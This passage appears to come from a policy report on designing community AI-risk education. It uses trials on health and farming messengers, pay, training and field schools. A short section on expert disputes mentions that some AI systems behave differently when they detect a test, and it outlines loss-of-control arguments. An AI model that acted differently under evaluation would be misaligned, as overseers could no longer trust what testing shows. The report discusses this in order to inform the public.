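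Over the following year, 28% fewer girls became pregnant in the schools that had the visit. The drop was concentrated in pregnancies by older men. Training teachers in the official curriculum did not measurably change the number of pregnancies. Dupas did not test the girls for HIV, and used pregnancy as a sign of unprotected sex. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of content, because an outsider gave one lesson and the girls' own teachers gave the other.

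The two experiments are consistent if detail helps mainly when it lets people rank the choices they have. The Kenyan girls learned that one kind of partner was much riskier than another, and they could act on it. The Bangladeshi families already knew from the label whether they needed to move.

People can also miss something that is in front of them. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow their crop by tying cuttings to lines in shallow water. The farmers paid close attention to spacing, but most could not say how big their cuttings were, although size affected their income. The researchers ran trials of different sizes on the farmers' own plots, but the farmers changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary of which size had done best.

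No one has run these experiments with AI, but each suggests something for a programme to try:

- The nearest thing to a well test is a list of every automated system that the county uses, with what each one decides and who can overrule it. A general warning about biased algorithms is like general information about arsenic.
- The nearest thing to Dupas's infection rates is a comparison of situations people can choose between, such as asking a chatbot to draft a letter and asking it how much of a medicine to take.
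- The nearest thing to the seaweed summary is the county's own record. Residents may never notice that its software makes mistakes until someone shows them how many people appealed last year and how many won.

### What researchers know, dispute and cannot say

Because so much about AI risk is unsettled, the planner has to sort each claim before a messenger repeats it.

Some claims about AI are well documented, and messengers can teach them as fact, although nobody knows the full scale of the problems. Chatbots state false things with confidence. Criminals use AI to clone voices for fraud and to break into computer networks. Automated decisions can ruin people's lives. The Dutch tax authority, for example, relied partly on a risk-scoring algorithm when it wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

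The most convenient summary of the evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, published in February 2026, concentrates on risks from the most capable systems, so it gives much less room to discrimination and privacy than the first did. A county that copied its list of risks would leave out hiring algorithms that reject applicants.

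Bengio's team judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control but were getting better at relevant tasks, such as working without supervision. The team also reported that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Companies have since replaced those systems, so a messenger who repeats the judgement now should give its date.

The argument that AI could cause human extinction combines several claims: AI systems learn to improve AI and so become far more capable than people, they turn out to have goals their makers did not intend, and people can't stop them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that all of this will almost certainly happen if anyone builds such a system with current methods. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) examines that book and a second forecast claim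 by claim and rejects their conclusion. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy slowly, as earlier technologies did, and that people can control it by ordinary means such as audits and limits on what a system may do.

The main points in dispute are:

- whether AI that helps to build better AI will speed progress up enormously, or soon run short of computing power and of time for experiments
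- whether developers can tell that a system has learned the goals they intended, when some systems behave differently if they detect a test
- whether companies and governments would notice trouble early enough to act on it

El Louadi's article dates from November 2025, and AI has become much more capable since. Anyone relying on the article should recheck each step of its argument, though this doesn't prove the other side right.

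Surveys show that AI researchers disagree about the risk. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 of them about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5% on the main version of the question, and more than a third gave 10% or higher. These answers are only opinions, and most of the researchers invited did not reply.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes two camps of experts, those who see AI as a tool that people can control and those who see it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Experts in the survey also read articles on AI safety. Their concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to show that the reading caused it. A county meeting probably won't settle the disagreement either.

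Experts also differ over which risks deserve attention. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8% chose the most common answer, weapons and cyberattacks, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%, so even the most common answer got only about twice that share. A programme that presents one risk as the experts' top concern therefore exaggerates how much they agree.

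Some questions about AI risk have no known answer. Nobody can measure the probability of losing control of AI, because it has never happened and researchers have no agreed way to calculate it. Nobody knows how well laboratory tests predict what a system will do once millions of people use it, or how many jobs AI will have replaced in ten years. Messengers should practise saying "we don't know" to these questions, because it is the correct answer.

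Presenting two sides misleads people when one side is much stronger. Journalists did this for years with climate change, despite overwhelming evidence that humans cause it. Messengers would make the same mistake if they presented two sides on documented AI harms, such as criminals cloning voices. But experts do disagree about loss of control, so a messenger who left one camp out would be misleading people.

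### What people overlook, and how warnings affect them

People already know about some of AI's faults. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States, using 24 short scenarios about a fictional chatbot called Waso. They based the scenarios on publicly reported incidents, and eight specialists checked which kind of failure each one showed. In one scenario, someone asks Waso for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy.

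Participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that come from companies' earlier decisions, such as how they collect data. Many still thought that users and the public should help deal with the risks, along with companies and governments. A person can therefore be good at using AI and still not know about the decisions that most need public scrutiny, much as the seaweed farmers paid attention to spacing but not size. The sample came from an online panel, whose members probably use computers more than the average person at a county meeting.

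This suggests spending less time teaching that chatbots make things up and more on who decides what data a system uses and when it is ready for release.

Critics of extinction talk worry that it draws attention away from harms that are happening now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments, which showed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain news headlines that presented AI in different ways, including as a threat to humanity. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but left them just as worried about present harms, which concerned them more. A planner can therefore mention both without much fear that one will distract from the other.

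The experiments measured what people said soon after reading a few headlines, not what they remember a month later or what a politician puts on the agenda. They also can't show that a meeting has time for both subjects. Someone who spends 15 of 20 minutes on extinction leaves five minutes for everything else, however the audience feels about it.

Campaigners have their own reasons to focus on nearby harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organisations that try to raise public concern about AI, argue that warnings of extinction have not led to lasting public pressure. They say that people avoid thinking about death, find it hard to picture exponential growth and don't see themselves in the story. They report evidence that concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health.

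This may well be right, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi on what worries people more. But Trippenbach and colleagues are looking for messages that mobilise people, and a programme that chose its topics that way would be choosing them for how much they alarm people. A programme that aims at informed demand has better reasons to begin with present harms, because the evidence for them is firmer and people can do something about them.

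### A seven-point message for a county meeting

The following example covers loss of control, the hardest subject, and takes about two minutes to read aloud. The number of points need not be exactly seven, but BRAC's experience suggests that ten are too many.

1. Some AI systems now do things as well as answer questions. Give one a goal and it can write programs, use websites and work for hours with little supervision.
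2. Some experts fear that future systems could act against our wishes and that nobody would be able to stop them. They call this losing control.
3. Other experts think that this is far-fetched, or that we can prevent it by ordinary means. There are respected scientists on both sides.
4. Nobody can measure the chance. You can test a well for poison, but there is no such test for this.
5. Other harms are already here. Criminals copy people's voices to steal money, and computer systems sometimes turn people down by mistake.
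6. Three questions help with all of these. Who checks the system? Who can switch it off? Who puts it right when it goes wrong?
7. You can ask the county those questions about any system it uses. You may want the system, refuse it or set conditions. Here is the number to ring.

Points 6 and 7 correspond to making the solution in BRAC's teaching. Residents who remember only these two points can still ask a useful question, and without them the other points aren't much use. The message leaves out the 5% figure from the researchers' survey because many listeners would remember it as a measurement. It also leaves out how AI systems work, much as BRAC dropped its explanation of how diarrhoea spreads.

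**Owner.** One named person, such as the head of the county extension office, answers for the wording and prints their name and telephone number on every copy. (Who should approve the text, and how to keep funders out of it, is a matter for a later section.)

This version would be marked "Written December 2026. Do not use after 31 March 2027." Its owner would review it every three months, or sooner if Bengio's team publishes a new edition or a serious incident makes one of the points wrong. Point 1 will probably go out of date first. Points 6 and 7 may last for years, though someone should ring the number before every meeting to check that it works.

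Anyone may report a mistake in a sheet, and its owner replies within five working days. If the mistake could cost someone money or stop them reaching the right office, the owner tells every messenger that day to stop using the sheet. For any other factual mistake, messengers read out the old and new wording at the next meeting of each group that heard it. The owner keeps a public list of corrections. This works only if messengers record where and when they used each version, much as BRAC's teachers wrote down the name and address of every woman they taught.

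Before anyone uses the sheet, the owner should test it on two audiences. The first is a pair of researchers, one who takes loss of control seriously and one who doesn't. Each should say whether the message describes their view in terms they would accept. If either objects, the owner changes the wording.

The other audience is about 20 residents, who hear the message once and explain it to someone else in their own words a week later. The owner should listen for people who have reversed the message, as the mothers did when they swapped the pinches and the scoops. "The experts say AI is going to take over" and "the experts say there's nothing in it" are both failures. If several people make the same mistake, the wording is at fault. The owner should also ask residents to name one system in the county that they could ask the three questions about. BRAC's mothers could recite the recipe without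 seeing that it applied to the illness in front of them, and a resident who can't name a system has the same problem.

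## Choosing, training and paying the messengers

The county sheet on loss of control takes about two minutes to read aloud, and then people ask questions that it doesn't answer. A specialist could answer more of them, but listeners may find a neighbour easier to believe. Economists have compared the two kinds of messenger in farming and in vaccination, and in both the less qualified messengers persuaded more people, although in farming this happened only when they could earn a reward.

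### Agents, lead farmers and peers in Malawi

In 2009 more than half of Malawi's extension posts were vacant, and the average agent was responsible for about 2,450 households. The ministry of agriculture had begun asking agents to work through one "lead farmer" in each village. *Social Learning and Communication* (BenYishay and Mobarak, 2014) compared that approach with two others in 168 villages across eight districts.

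A lottery decided who would teach in each village. In 25 villages the extension agent taught alone. In 50 the agent trained a lead farmer, someone literate, seen by the community as a leader, and usually with more land than most. In 45 the agent trained five peer farmers, ordinary farmers from different social groups nominated at a village meeting. The remaining 48 villages got no new teaching and served as the comparison.

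The agents took a three-day course in one technique. In dry districts they learned pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold moisture. In wetter districts they learned a way of composting crop residues. Both techniques were almost unknown. In the comparison villages, 12% of farmers had heard of pit planting and 1% had ever tried it.

In half the villages of each kind, the researchers promised the messengers a reward. In the first year, messengers earned it if a random sample of farmers raised their average score on a test about the technique by 20 percentage points. In the second year, they earned it if the share of farmers using the technique rose by 20 percentage points. An agent could earn a bicycle, a lead farmer a large bag of fertiliser, and each peer a package of legume seed. Each village's rewards were worth about $80 in total, or roughly 74 cents per household.

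Peers who were offered no reward did little. After one season, they scored about as badly on the test as untrained peers chosen at meetings elsewhere. According to J-PAL's *Promoting Sustainable Farming Practices in Malawi*, 39% of them held at least one training session or demonstration, compared with 81% of the peers who could earn seed. These peers also scored about twice as well as the untrained ones, and more of them tried the technique on their own land.

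Their neighbours then adopted the techniques too. The table shows, for villages where messengers could earn a reward, how much higher the share of households using each technique was than in the comparison villages, in percentage points. The two accounts of the trial give different figures, but in both, peers achieved the largest gains.

| Messenger (with reward) | Pit planting, BenYishay and Mobarak | Pit planting, J-PAL | Composting, BenYishay and Mobarak | Composting, J-PAL |
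|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension agent | 5.5 | 0 | 19.0 | 12.6 |
| Lead farmer | 6.3 | 7 | 14.4 | 27.5 |
| Five peer farmers | 10.2 | 14 | 26.1 | 39.1 |

Without rewards, few messengers changed what farmers did. BenYishay and Mobarak estimate that unrewarded agents raised adoption of pit planting by about two percentage points, and that no unrewarded messenger raised adoption of composting.

Villages with peers had five of them, while villages with a lead farmer had only one. The researchers wanted each approach to cost the ministry about the same, so the trial is better evidence about how to spend a given budget than about which kind of messenger is most persuasive. To check whether the extra messengers explained the result, they compared large villages that had peers with small villages that had a lead farmer, so that each messenger had about as many households to reach. Peers with rewards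 still did better.

Villagers rated lead farmers as more trustworthy and as better farmers than the peers, and talked to them more often. But 43% of villagers thought that the average peer's farm was about the size of their own, against 34% for the lead farmer. The peers whose farms were most like their neighbours' persuaded the most people, while having more relatives or friends in the village made no such difference. Farmers seem to have wanted evidence that the method would work on land like theirs. Villagers rated rewarded peers as more honest and knowledgeable than unrewarded ones, so the rewards did not damage the peers' reputation.

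The trial's less famous results on farmers' knowledge matter more for AI literacy work, which aims first at understanding. In the first year's knowledge test, farmers scored highest in villages where an agent had taught with no reward on offer. They scored 18 to 20 points above the comparison villages, which averaged 9 out of 100. The gain was 12 points where peers could earn a reward and 6 where agents could. These results favour salaried professionals, but BenYishay and Mobarak call the agents' result surprising, and with about a dozen villages in each group of agents, luck may have played a part.

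Composting also spread much further than pit planting, but the researchers found no clear rise in maize yields from it. Pit planting raised yields by 11% to 18% of the earlier average in villages where peers could earn rewards. Because the second-year reward depended on adoption, peers earned the same seed for spreading either technique, even though composting may not have raised yields.

### The same actor with and without a white coat

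In Malawi the messengers differed in number, effort and knowledge as well as status. Alsan and Eichmeyer (2024), in *Experimental Evidence on the Effectiveness of Nonexperts for Improving Vaccine Demand*, held the first three constant. They filmed actors reading the same 40-second script about the flu vaccine, once in a white coat and stethoscope and once in a plain short-sleeved shirt. Over the winters of 2019–20 and 2020–21 they showed the films online to American men without a college education who had not had that season's flu vaccine.

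The comparison between coat and shirt involved 845 Black men, all of whom saw a Black actor. They rated the man in the shirt about half a standard deviation less qualified and trustworthy on medical matters, but they remembered slightly more of the message when he delivered it. They were also 8.8 percentage points more willing to have a COVID-19 vaccine after hearing it from him, though their willingness to have a flu vaccine did not differ overall. The lay messenger had the largest effect on men who had never had a flu vaccine, whose intention to have either vaccine rose by nearly half.

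In a second survey at least two weeks later, men who had seen the lay messenger were 15 percentage points more likely to report that they or someone in their household had received a flu vaccine. That evidence is weaker, because many men did not answer the second survey and pharmacies recorded under 1% of the study's free-vaccine coupons as used.

Eichmeyer suggested on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* that the most hesitant men may distrust the medical profession as a whole, which gives an advantage to someone outside it. Doctors can also address that distrust themselves. Black men rated the message more highly when white actors in white coats added a short admission that the medical community might have broken people's trust in the past, but the admission had no clear effect on who got vaccinated.

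In both experiments, the messengers people rated lower persuaded more people. A planner who hires the people residents say they would trust to explain AI could therefore choose badly.

The experiment doesn't show that any neighbour would do, because the men in shirts read a script that somebody else had checked. A real neighbour has to answer follow-up questions unaided, and may pass on a mistake just as persuasively. Vaccination is also recommended, so the researchers could treat more persuasion as better. Some claims about AI risk are disputed, so the relevant result here is the small gain in what people remembered.

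### What a recruitment poster changes

Malawi's peer farmers already lived in the village and needed only a reason to act. A programme that hires people has to consider who will apply, and several trials show that the job advertisement affects who does.

In 2010 Zambia's government created a salaried job for community health workers and set out to place two in each of 167 rural communities. Officials hoped that a civil service job would attract capable people but worried that it would put off those who mainly wanted to help. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this with recruitment posters (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, 2020). In some districts the poster read, "Want to serve your community?" In others it advertised a chance to "boost your career" and listed the better-paid jobs above this one, up to doctor.

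Once hired, all the workers got the same information about promotion and trained together for a year, so the researchers could attribute later differences to the kind of person each poster had attracted. Applicants who responded to the career poster were on average more able and cared less about helping others. But the most able applicants cared just as much about helping others whichever poster they had answered, and the selection panels mostly hired the most able.

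The workers hired through the career poster made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at the health centre, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25%. These effects are very large for a change of wording, but the separate sources of data on visits, clinic use and children's weight agree with one another.

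The advertised career had mostly not materialised by 2019. Only five of the original 307 workers had applied for training towards a higher post, and the ministry had granted study leave to three. A programme that advertises a career in AI education should have one to offer, because people will find out if it doesn't.

In Uganda, a promise of money had a worse effect. In *Financial Incentives as Signals*, Deserranno (2019) varied what women expected to earn as health promoters for BRAC, a job that combined giving health advice with selling health products. Among 4,863 potential applicants, 36% more women applied when expected earnings were higher, according to a summary of the paper. But higher pay led women to think that the job did less good for the community, which discouraged the most socially motivated from applying. Socially motivated women tended to stay longer and perform better.

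The two results conflict less than they seem to. In Zambia, panels could choose among applicants, and if they had hired at random, their recruits would have been less public-spirited on average. In Uganda, higher pay made vacancies more likely to be filled, which suggests that recruiters had fewer people to choose from. The jobs also differed. A government career alongside nurses and doctors still sounds like public service, whereas high earnings from door-to-door selling sound like business.

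The Zambian effect may be unusually large. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a set of slides on services that report and trace contagious diseases, concludes that pay and community monitoring improved the work, while changes in recruitment made little difference.

Recruiting messengers for AI also raises a difficulty that none of these trials faced. A health programme loses nothing by hiring people who care passionately about child health, but an advertisement that asks people to "help protect humanity from AI" would attract those who have already made up their minds, as would one that invites them to "bring the AI revolution to your town". A recruiter could advertise the job as explaining things and listening to people, and ask each applicant to put the case for the view they disagree with, since someone who can't do that fairly in an interview is unlikely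 to do it at a county meeting.

### Health workers who sell

Living Goods, a charity based in the United States, started a programme in Uganda with BRAC that pays health workers partly through sales. Each worker visits homes, gives advice and sells products such as bed nets, diarrhoea treatment, soap and solar lights. She buys the products wholesale and keeps the margin. She also gets about 65 US cents for registering a pregnant woman or visiting a newborn.

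Björkman Nyqvist, Guariso and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Child Mortality in the Last Mile*, randomly assigned 214 villages to have the programme or not. After three years, deaths of children under five were 27% lower in the villages with promoters. The programme cost about $68 per year of life saved, which compares well with similar programmes. Promoters earned about $174 a year and spent eight hours a week meeting households.

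This became a strong argument for paying health workers through sales, but the trial compared villages that had promoters with villages that did not. Some of the gain may have come from having anyone visit, and Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the payments. Promoters also learned in their business training to build up customers by giving free advice and visiting newborns, so the wish to sell could have helped the teaching.

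*When Financial Incentives Backfire* (Wagner, Asiimwe and Levine, 2020) made the more direct comparison, also in Uganda. Health workers were randomly assigned either to sell a treatment for childhood diarrhoea door to door and keep the profit, or to deliver it free. The sellers had more to gain from each visit but made substantially fewer visits. Interviews suggested that selling carried a social penalty. Asking a neighbour with a sick child for money is awkward, and it may be more so for a single medicine than for a basket of soap and solar lights, which people expect to pay for. This might explain why promoters in the Living Goods trial kept visiting.

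The Living Goods result has also been hard to repeat on a larger scale. J-PAL's *Scaling Up an Entrepreneurial Model of Community Health Delivery in Uganda* describes a second trial in 500 villages, with the same two weeks of initial training and the same payment for newborn visits. According to Awor, Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues (2025), two charities ran the programme in different regions, and a review halfway through found only small improvements. One charity then made major changes, and by the end child deaths in its area had fallen by 28%. The other made minor changes and had no significant fall.

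The changes are the most likely reason, but the charities also worked in different places with different staff, and nobody assigned the changes at random. Either way, the payment scheme was associated with a 27% fall in deaths in one trial but with little improvement in the first half of the next.

A fixed wage with a modest bonus is probably the safest arrangement on present evidence. Okech, Gitau and colleagues recommend it in *Effects of Financial Compensation Structures on Community Health Worker Performance*, based on a non-randomized comparison of payment schemes in Uganda, though nine of the ten authors work for Living Goods. Deserranno, Caria and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment in Sierra Leone, reported in *The Allocation of Incentives in Multi-Layered Organizations*, and found that a bonus shared equally by a health worker and her supervisor raised completed visits by 61% more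 than a bonus that went wholly to either of them.

Rewards other than money can motivate messengers. When a public health organisation in Zambia recruited people to sell condoms, those offered a non-financial reward put in more effort than those offered a commission, and the non-financial reward was more cost-effective.

### How long to train, and how often

Programmes with good results have trained their workers for very different lengths of time. Zambia's health workers trained for a year. Living Goods promoters had two weeks of health and business lessons, had to pass a skills test before starting, and then had a refresher day every month. In Malawi, agents trained for three days and then taught the technique to farmers. None of these studies varied the length of training while keeping everything else the same, so their results don't show how long training should last.

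Workers have limited knowledge after a short course. When Living Goods and BRAC tested 196 promoters in 2012, the average promoter could name about half of the warning signs for diarrhoea, malaria and problems in pregnancy and birth, even with monthly refreshers. She did better on the most common signs. This was apparently enough to help save lives, because her job was to spot the obvious cases and send the rest to a clinic. A messenger on AI risk could work in the same way, learning a few points thoroughly and referring all other questions to a telephone line.

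Knowledge also fades fast when people don't use it. The mothers BRAC taught were much more likely to make the solution dangerously salty a year after the lesson than a month after it. Malawi's unrewarded peer farmers showed little sign of their training after a single growing season, though some may never have learned the technique. Studies of resuscitation training, where instructors can measure performance on a dummy, commonly find that skills decline within three to six months.

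An AI programme should therefore expect to retrain its messengers at least every three months, which is also how often the county sheet comes up for review. The Living Goods refresher days are a good model because they both went over old material and introduced new products. For AI, half a day might be enough for each messenger to give the talk from memory, have any mistakes corrected, and go through the changes to the sheet. Messengers who give the talk every week will need less retraining than those who give it twice a year, so it makes sense to train fewer people and have each of them give the talk more often.

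### Health workers who trusted the app

All of this assumes that the messengers understand AI, but many of the people best placed to do the job don't. Before chatbots became common, Chinasa Okolo and colleagues studied how India's ASHAs thought about AI tools for health work. According to the summary in *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), the workers knew little about AI and were fairly open to using it, but often assumed that it could not be wrong. A follow-up study gave workers simple graphics explaining why an app had reached its diagnosis, and many misread them.

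Vota (2026), in *Community Health Workers Are Right to Distrust Artificial Intelligence Solutions*, gives more detail on research in rural Uttar Pradesh, where researchers asked health workers what they would do if a diagnostic app got a diagnosis wrong. Twelve said they would check again with the same app. One explained that "the app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy". These workers were probably thinking of thermometers and scales, for which repeating a measurement is good practice. Repeating a check with the app does not catch an error that the software makes every time.

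Vota mostly argues the opposite, that many health workers distrust AI tools and have good reasons to. He writes that governments use health apps to watch the workers and that the tools add unpaid work. He also notes that of 86 randomised trials of AI health tools from 2018 to 2023, only four took place in low- and middle-income countries. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) reviews other research that found mixed attitudes among Indian health workers, who valued quick access to medical knowledge but worried about errors and about who would take the blame. A worker can distrust the ministry that hands out an app and still believe the app's diagnoses.

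Someone who is good at explaining vaccines may not be good at explaining AI, and a messenger who believes that machines don't make mistakes will teach that to others. Planners could check for this with a short exercise before sending anyone to a meeting. The trainer shows the trainee three chatbot answers on a subject she knows well, one of them wrong, and asks which one she doubts and how she would check it. If she would ring a clinic or look at the official form, she has learned the habit the programme aims to teach residents, but if she would ask the chatbot again, she isn't ready.

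Trainers might also have messengers practise with a chatbot playing a doubtful resident. *We Are Tired of Explaining* discusses this kind of role-play for health workers, and points out that their tendency to defer to AI, even when it is wrong, affects how a trainer should present the chatbot. Trainers should present it as a practice partner and judge the answers themselves.

### Who would be believed about AI

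Very few studies have compared messengers on AI, so the choice has to rest on the farming and vaccine results. Nurses have topped Gallup's yearly American poll on honesty and ethics almost every year since 1999, and only about three in ten people have rated the clergy highly in recent polls, but general trust is a poor guide to choosing messengers. Villagers in Malawi rated lead farmers highly and then copied peer farmers. It is more useful to ask whether a messenger faces the same AI systems as the people they would be talking to.

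- Union stewards come closest to Malawi's peer farmers. A steward works under the same scheduling or monitoring software as the members and can raise it with the employer. Some listeners will assume that the steward is against the software before the talk begins, and stewards reach only people with a union.
- Librarians already help people with online forms and benefit claims, so they often meet someone at the moment when an automated decision has gone against them. They also have no obvious stake in what people conclude. They don't meet people who never visit a library.
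- Extension agents are used to turning research into advice and have a university to ring when they don't know the answer. In rural counties they are the obvious people to run the programme. Their service may also have a part in the National Science Foundation's new hubs, which count adoption, and an agent with both jobs could feel pressure to sound keen.
- Nurses see patients just as AI reaches the clinic, for example in software that writes up consultations. They have very little time, and it is hard to criticise a product that one's employer has bought.
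- Clergy see the same people every week and can fill a room. They are probably better as hosts than as speakers, particularly on loss of control, which some congregations would hear as a sermon about the end of the world.

The best arrangement is probably a salaried agent or librarian who knows the material and is accountable for it, working with several paid peers from the intended audience. Malawi's peer villages worked roughly this way, and it gives the peers someone to pass hard questions to. Five peers per agent is a reasonable place to start, given the lack of better evidence. A later section, on how knowledge spreads, covers whether the peers should also be well connected.

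A county could also run its own version of the white coat experiment for little money. It would film a steward, a librarian and a nurse reading the same two-minute message, show each film to a random third of a few hundred residents, and test them a week later on what they understood. The result would be specific to that county and message, but it would be better evidence than anyone has now.

### Paying for understanding

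Paying messengers by attendance would encourage them to give lurid talks, because those draw crowds. Bonuses for each resident who signs a petition or reports being worried would reward messengers for raising alarm, while bonuses for each new chatbot user would reward them for raising enthusiasm. The Malawi trial suggests basing pay on what a random sample of residents can do afterwards, as it did in its first year.

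The test can be designed so that messengers gain nothing by spreading alarm or enthusiasm. Suppose that residents read ten short plans for using AI in local services, five sound and five unsound, and decide which to accept. A resident who rejects all ten after learning that AI is dangerous gets five right, and so does one who accepts all ten after learning that AI is wonderful. The messenger's bonus rises only if residents can tell the sound plans from the unsound ones. Some of the sound plans should look alarming and some of the unsound ones attractive, and two reviewers with opposite views on AI should agree on the answers beforehand.

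Several details of the Malawi design are worth copying. Surveyors picked the households at random and changed many of them between rounds, so that messengers couldn't concentrate on a few. The peers earned the reward as a group. The target was a rise in the average score. A county should compare its own rise with that in a similar place without the programme, because people also learn about AI from the news.

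Bonus money should go to peers, while a salaried librarian should have hours set aside for the work. In Malawi, bonuses made unpaid peers far more effective but did not improve what the agents' pupils knew. The bonus should be small compared with the peers' basic pay, because a large one gives them a reason to coach people on the test. BRAC's teachers earned more when mothers could recite the message, and many of those mothers then did not use the solution. Testing people on new plans each time makes coaching harder.

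Paying messengers may make them less persuasive. In experiments that Knowledge at Wharton describes, people recorded video appeals for charity, and some of them earned money when viewers gave. Viewers donated less after watching those people, although nobody had told them about the payments. They apparently sensed that the appeal was less sincere. Villagers in Malawi had the opposite reaction to rewarded peers, perhaps because they could see those peers using the method on their own fields, which is harder to fake than a sincere voice. A messenger on AI risk has no field to show, but she can partly make up for this by telling people which AI tools she uses, which she has stopped using, and how she checks their output.

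The messenger should also tell residents who pays her, and that her bonus depends on how well they can judge the plans, whatever they decide about AI. Residents who know this can complain if she starts to push them one way. In India, performance pay for childcare workers and information for mothers each did almost nothing to reduce malnutrition on their own, but together they reduced it significantly, according to a study that Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues cite. The information presumably gave mothers a better idea of what to expect from the workers, and residents could benefit from similar information.

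## Choosing between visits, group meetings, phone messages and chatbots

A county that adopted the arrangement suggested above would have one salaried librarian and five paid peers. If each peer spent ten hours a week on home visits of 25 minutes, the length BRAC's teachers used, reaching 30,000 adults would take about five years, not counting travel and unanswered doors. The county sheet on loss of control expires after three months, so it would be out of date long before the visits were finished. Most residents will have to hear about AI in a way that takes less staff time, so the planner has to decide which lessons need a person.

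### A season at a farmer field school

Farmer field schools give people far more time than a visit does. By the 1980s rice farmers in Asia had sprayed so heavily that pests had become resistant and were destroying crops. To spray less, farmers had to know which insects eat the pests and how much damage a plant can take, and the right decision varied from field to field. In 1989 FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, introduced field schools in Indonesia where farmers could work it out for themselves.

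FAO's *Farmer Field School (FFS) Manual*, written for St Lucia, describes how to set up a field school. A farmer lends a plot, and everyone agrees beforehand that the group will make all the decisions about it. They also settle whether the owner will be compensated if the crop fails, an arrangement Porter had in Texas. At the first session, the 25 or so participants suggest their own rules, such as punctuality, and take a test in the field. Each stake around the plot has a question, a live sample and three answer boxes. For example, a farmer looks at an insect, decides whether it is a pest or eats pests, and drops a numbered card into a box. The facilitator uses the results to choose what to teach.

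After that the group meets weekly for the rest of the season. FAO's notes on Indonesian schools give the timetable of a typical morning:

- **7.30.** Groups of five walk into the rice, examine ten clumps of plants and collect insects. Each group then draws what it found and decides what the field needs that week. One member presents the decision, and the others question it.
- **10.30.** The group takes up a special topic, such as rats or fertiliser. The facilitator mostly asks questions.
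- **11.30.** A group exercise follows. At one school three lines of farmers each whispered a message from person to person, and it reached the end of none of them intact.
- **12.00.** The group reviews the morning and plans the next meeting.

The group also runs experiments. It farms one plot by the usual local methods and another by the new ones. It may cut a fifth of the shoots in a square metre of rice to imitate insect damage, then see at harvest how well the plants recovered. Or it may shut a spider in a netted pot with 40 planthoppers and count the survivors a week later. In the last weeks the farmers repeat the test and present their results to neighbours at a field day. The St Lucia schedule totals about 60 hours, compared with the 37 minutes a year that a villager in Chhattisgarh gets from a health worker.

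### What the schools achieved

Waddington, Snilstveit and colleagues (2014), in *Farmer Field Schools for Improving Farming Practices and Farmer Outcomes*, found 92 evaluations with some kind of comparison group. They considered only 15 reliable enough to guide policy, and none of the 92 had assigned farmers or villages at random. In the better studies, farmers who attended field schools on pest control used 23% less pesticide than comparison farmers. Field schools raised yields by 13% and profits by 19%, though only two studies measured profits.

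The yield estimate is more certain than the pesticide estimate. The fall in pesticide use could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 39%. A summary table in the same review, which covers one more study, gives a fall of 17% that could be due to chance. In the evaluations that Waddington and colleagues trusted least, the fall was 37%, which suggests that weak methods exaggerated the schools' effect.

Nearly all the gains come from small programmes that researchers followed for two years or less. The two evaluated national programmes, in Indonesia and Vietnam, showed no lasting benefit, and what participants learned rarely spread to their neighbours (the next section discusses why).

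Feder, Murgai and Quizon (2003), in *Sending Farmers Back to School*, studied the Indonesian programme by surveying 320 rice-growing households on Java in 1991 and again in 1999. Between the surveys, 112 of the households sent someone to a field school. Another 156 lived in the same villages but did not attend, and 52 lived in five villages that had no school. Yields fell and spending on pesticides rose in all three groups. Graduates did no better than the others once Feder and colleagues allowed for the graduates' faster yield growth before they enrolled. A simple comparison of graduates with their neighbours would have attributed that earlier difference to the school.

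Feder and colleagues suggest several reasons. Money reached the trainers late, so lessons no longer matched the growth of the rice, and many farmers missed sessions. The programme had to recruit many trainers, some of whom may have kept lecturing as before. Pesticides also made up less than a tenth of the cost of growing rice, so farmers had little to gain from using less. With only five comparison villages, the survey could have missed a modest benefit. *Farmer field schools* (Waddington and White, 2014) reports that a second analysis of the same data found a brief rise in yields but, like the first, no clear change in farming practices.

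Most field schools cost $20 to $40 per farmer, and a few expensive ones raise the average to $56. In Bolivia, teaching potato farmers about pests cost $76 per farmer through field schools, $26 through community workshops and less than $1 through radio. Waddington and White also cite a comparison in Bangladesh, where field schools gave worse value than a single field day for simple practices such as picking pests off vegetables, and worse value than visits from an agent for complex ones such as grafting.

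The schools also tended to attract people who already belonged to a farming association. In the studies that recorded membership, 41% of participants were members, compared with 13% of their neighbours. About a quarter of those who enrolled in one part of the Philippines dropped out, and in an Ecuadorian programme just over half of participants came to any given session. An evening course on AI would probably attract people who already go to meetings.

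Nobody has tested an AI field school, but the method could be adapted. Twenty residents might meet for two hours a week over 12 weeks. Instead of comparing two plots, they could do half of a task, such as answering letters to the council, with AI and half without, and log the time and mistakes for each. Each week they could also ask the same chatbot the same five questions and note what changed. For the test, they might listen to a recorded voice and decide whether it was real. An agent who ran four courses a year would reach 80 people, so places should go to those who will use the training on behalf of others, such as the programme's own peers and members of local committees.

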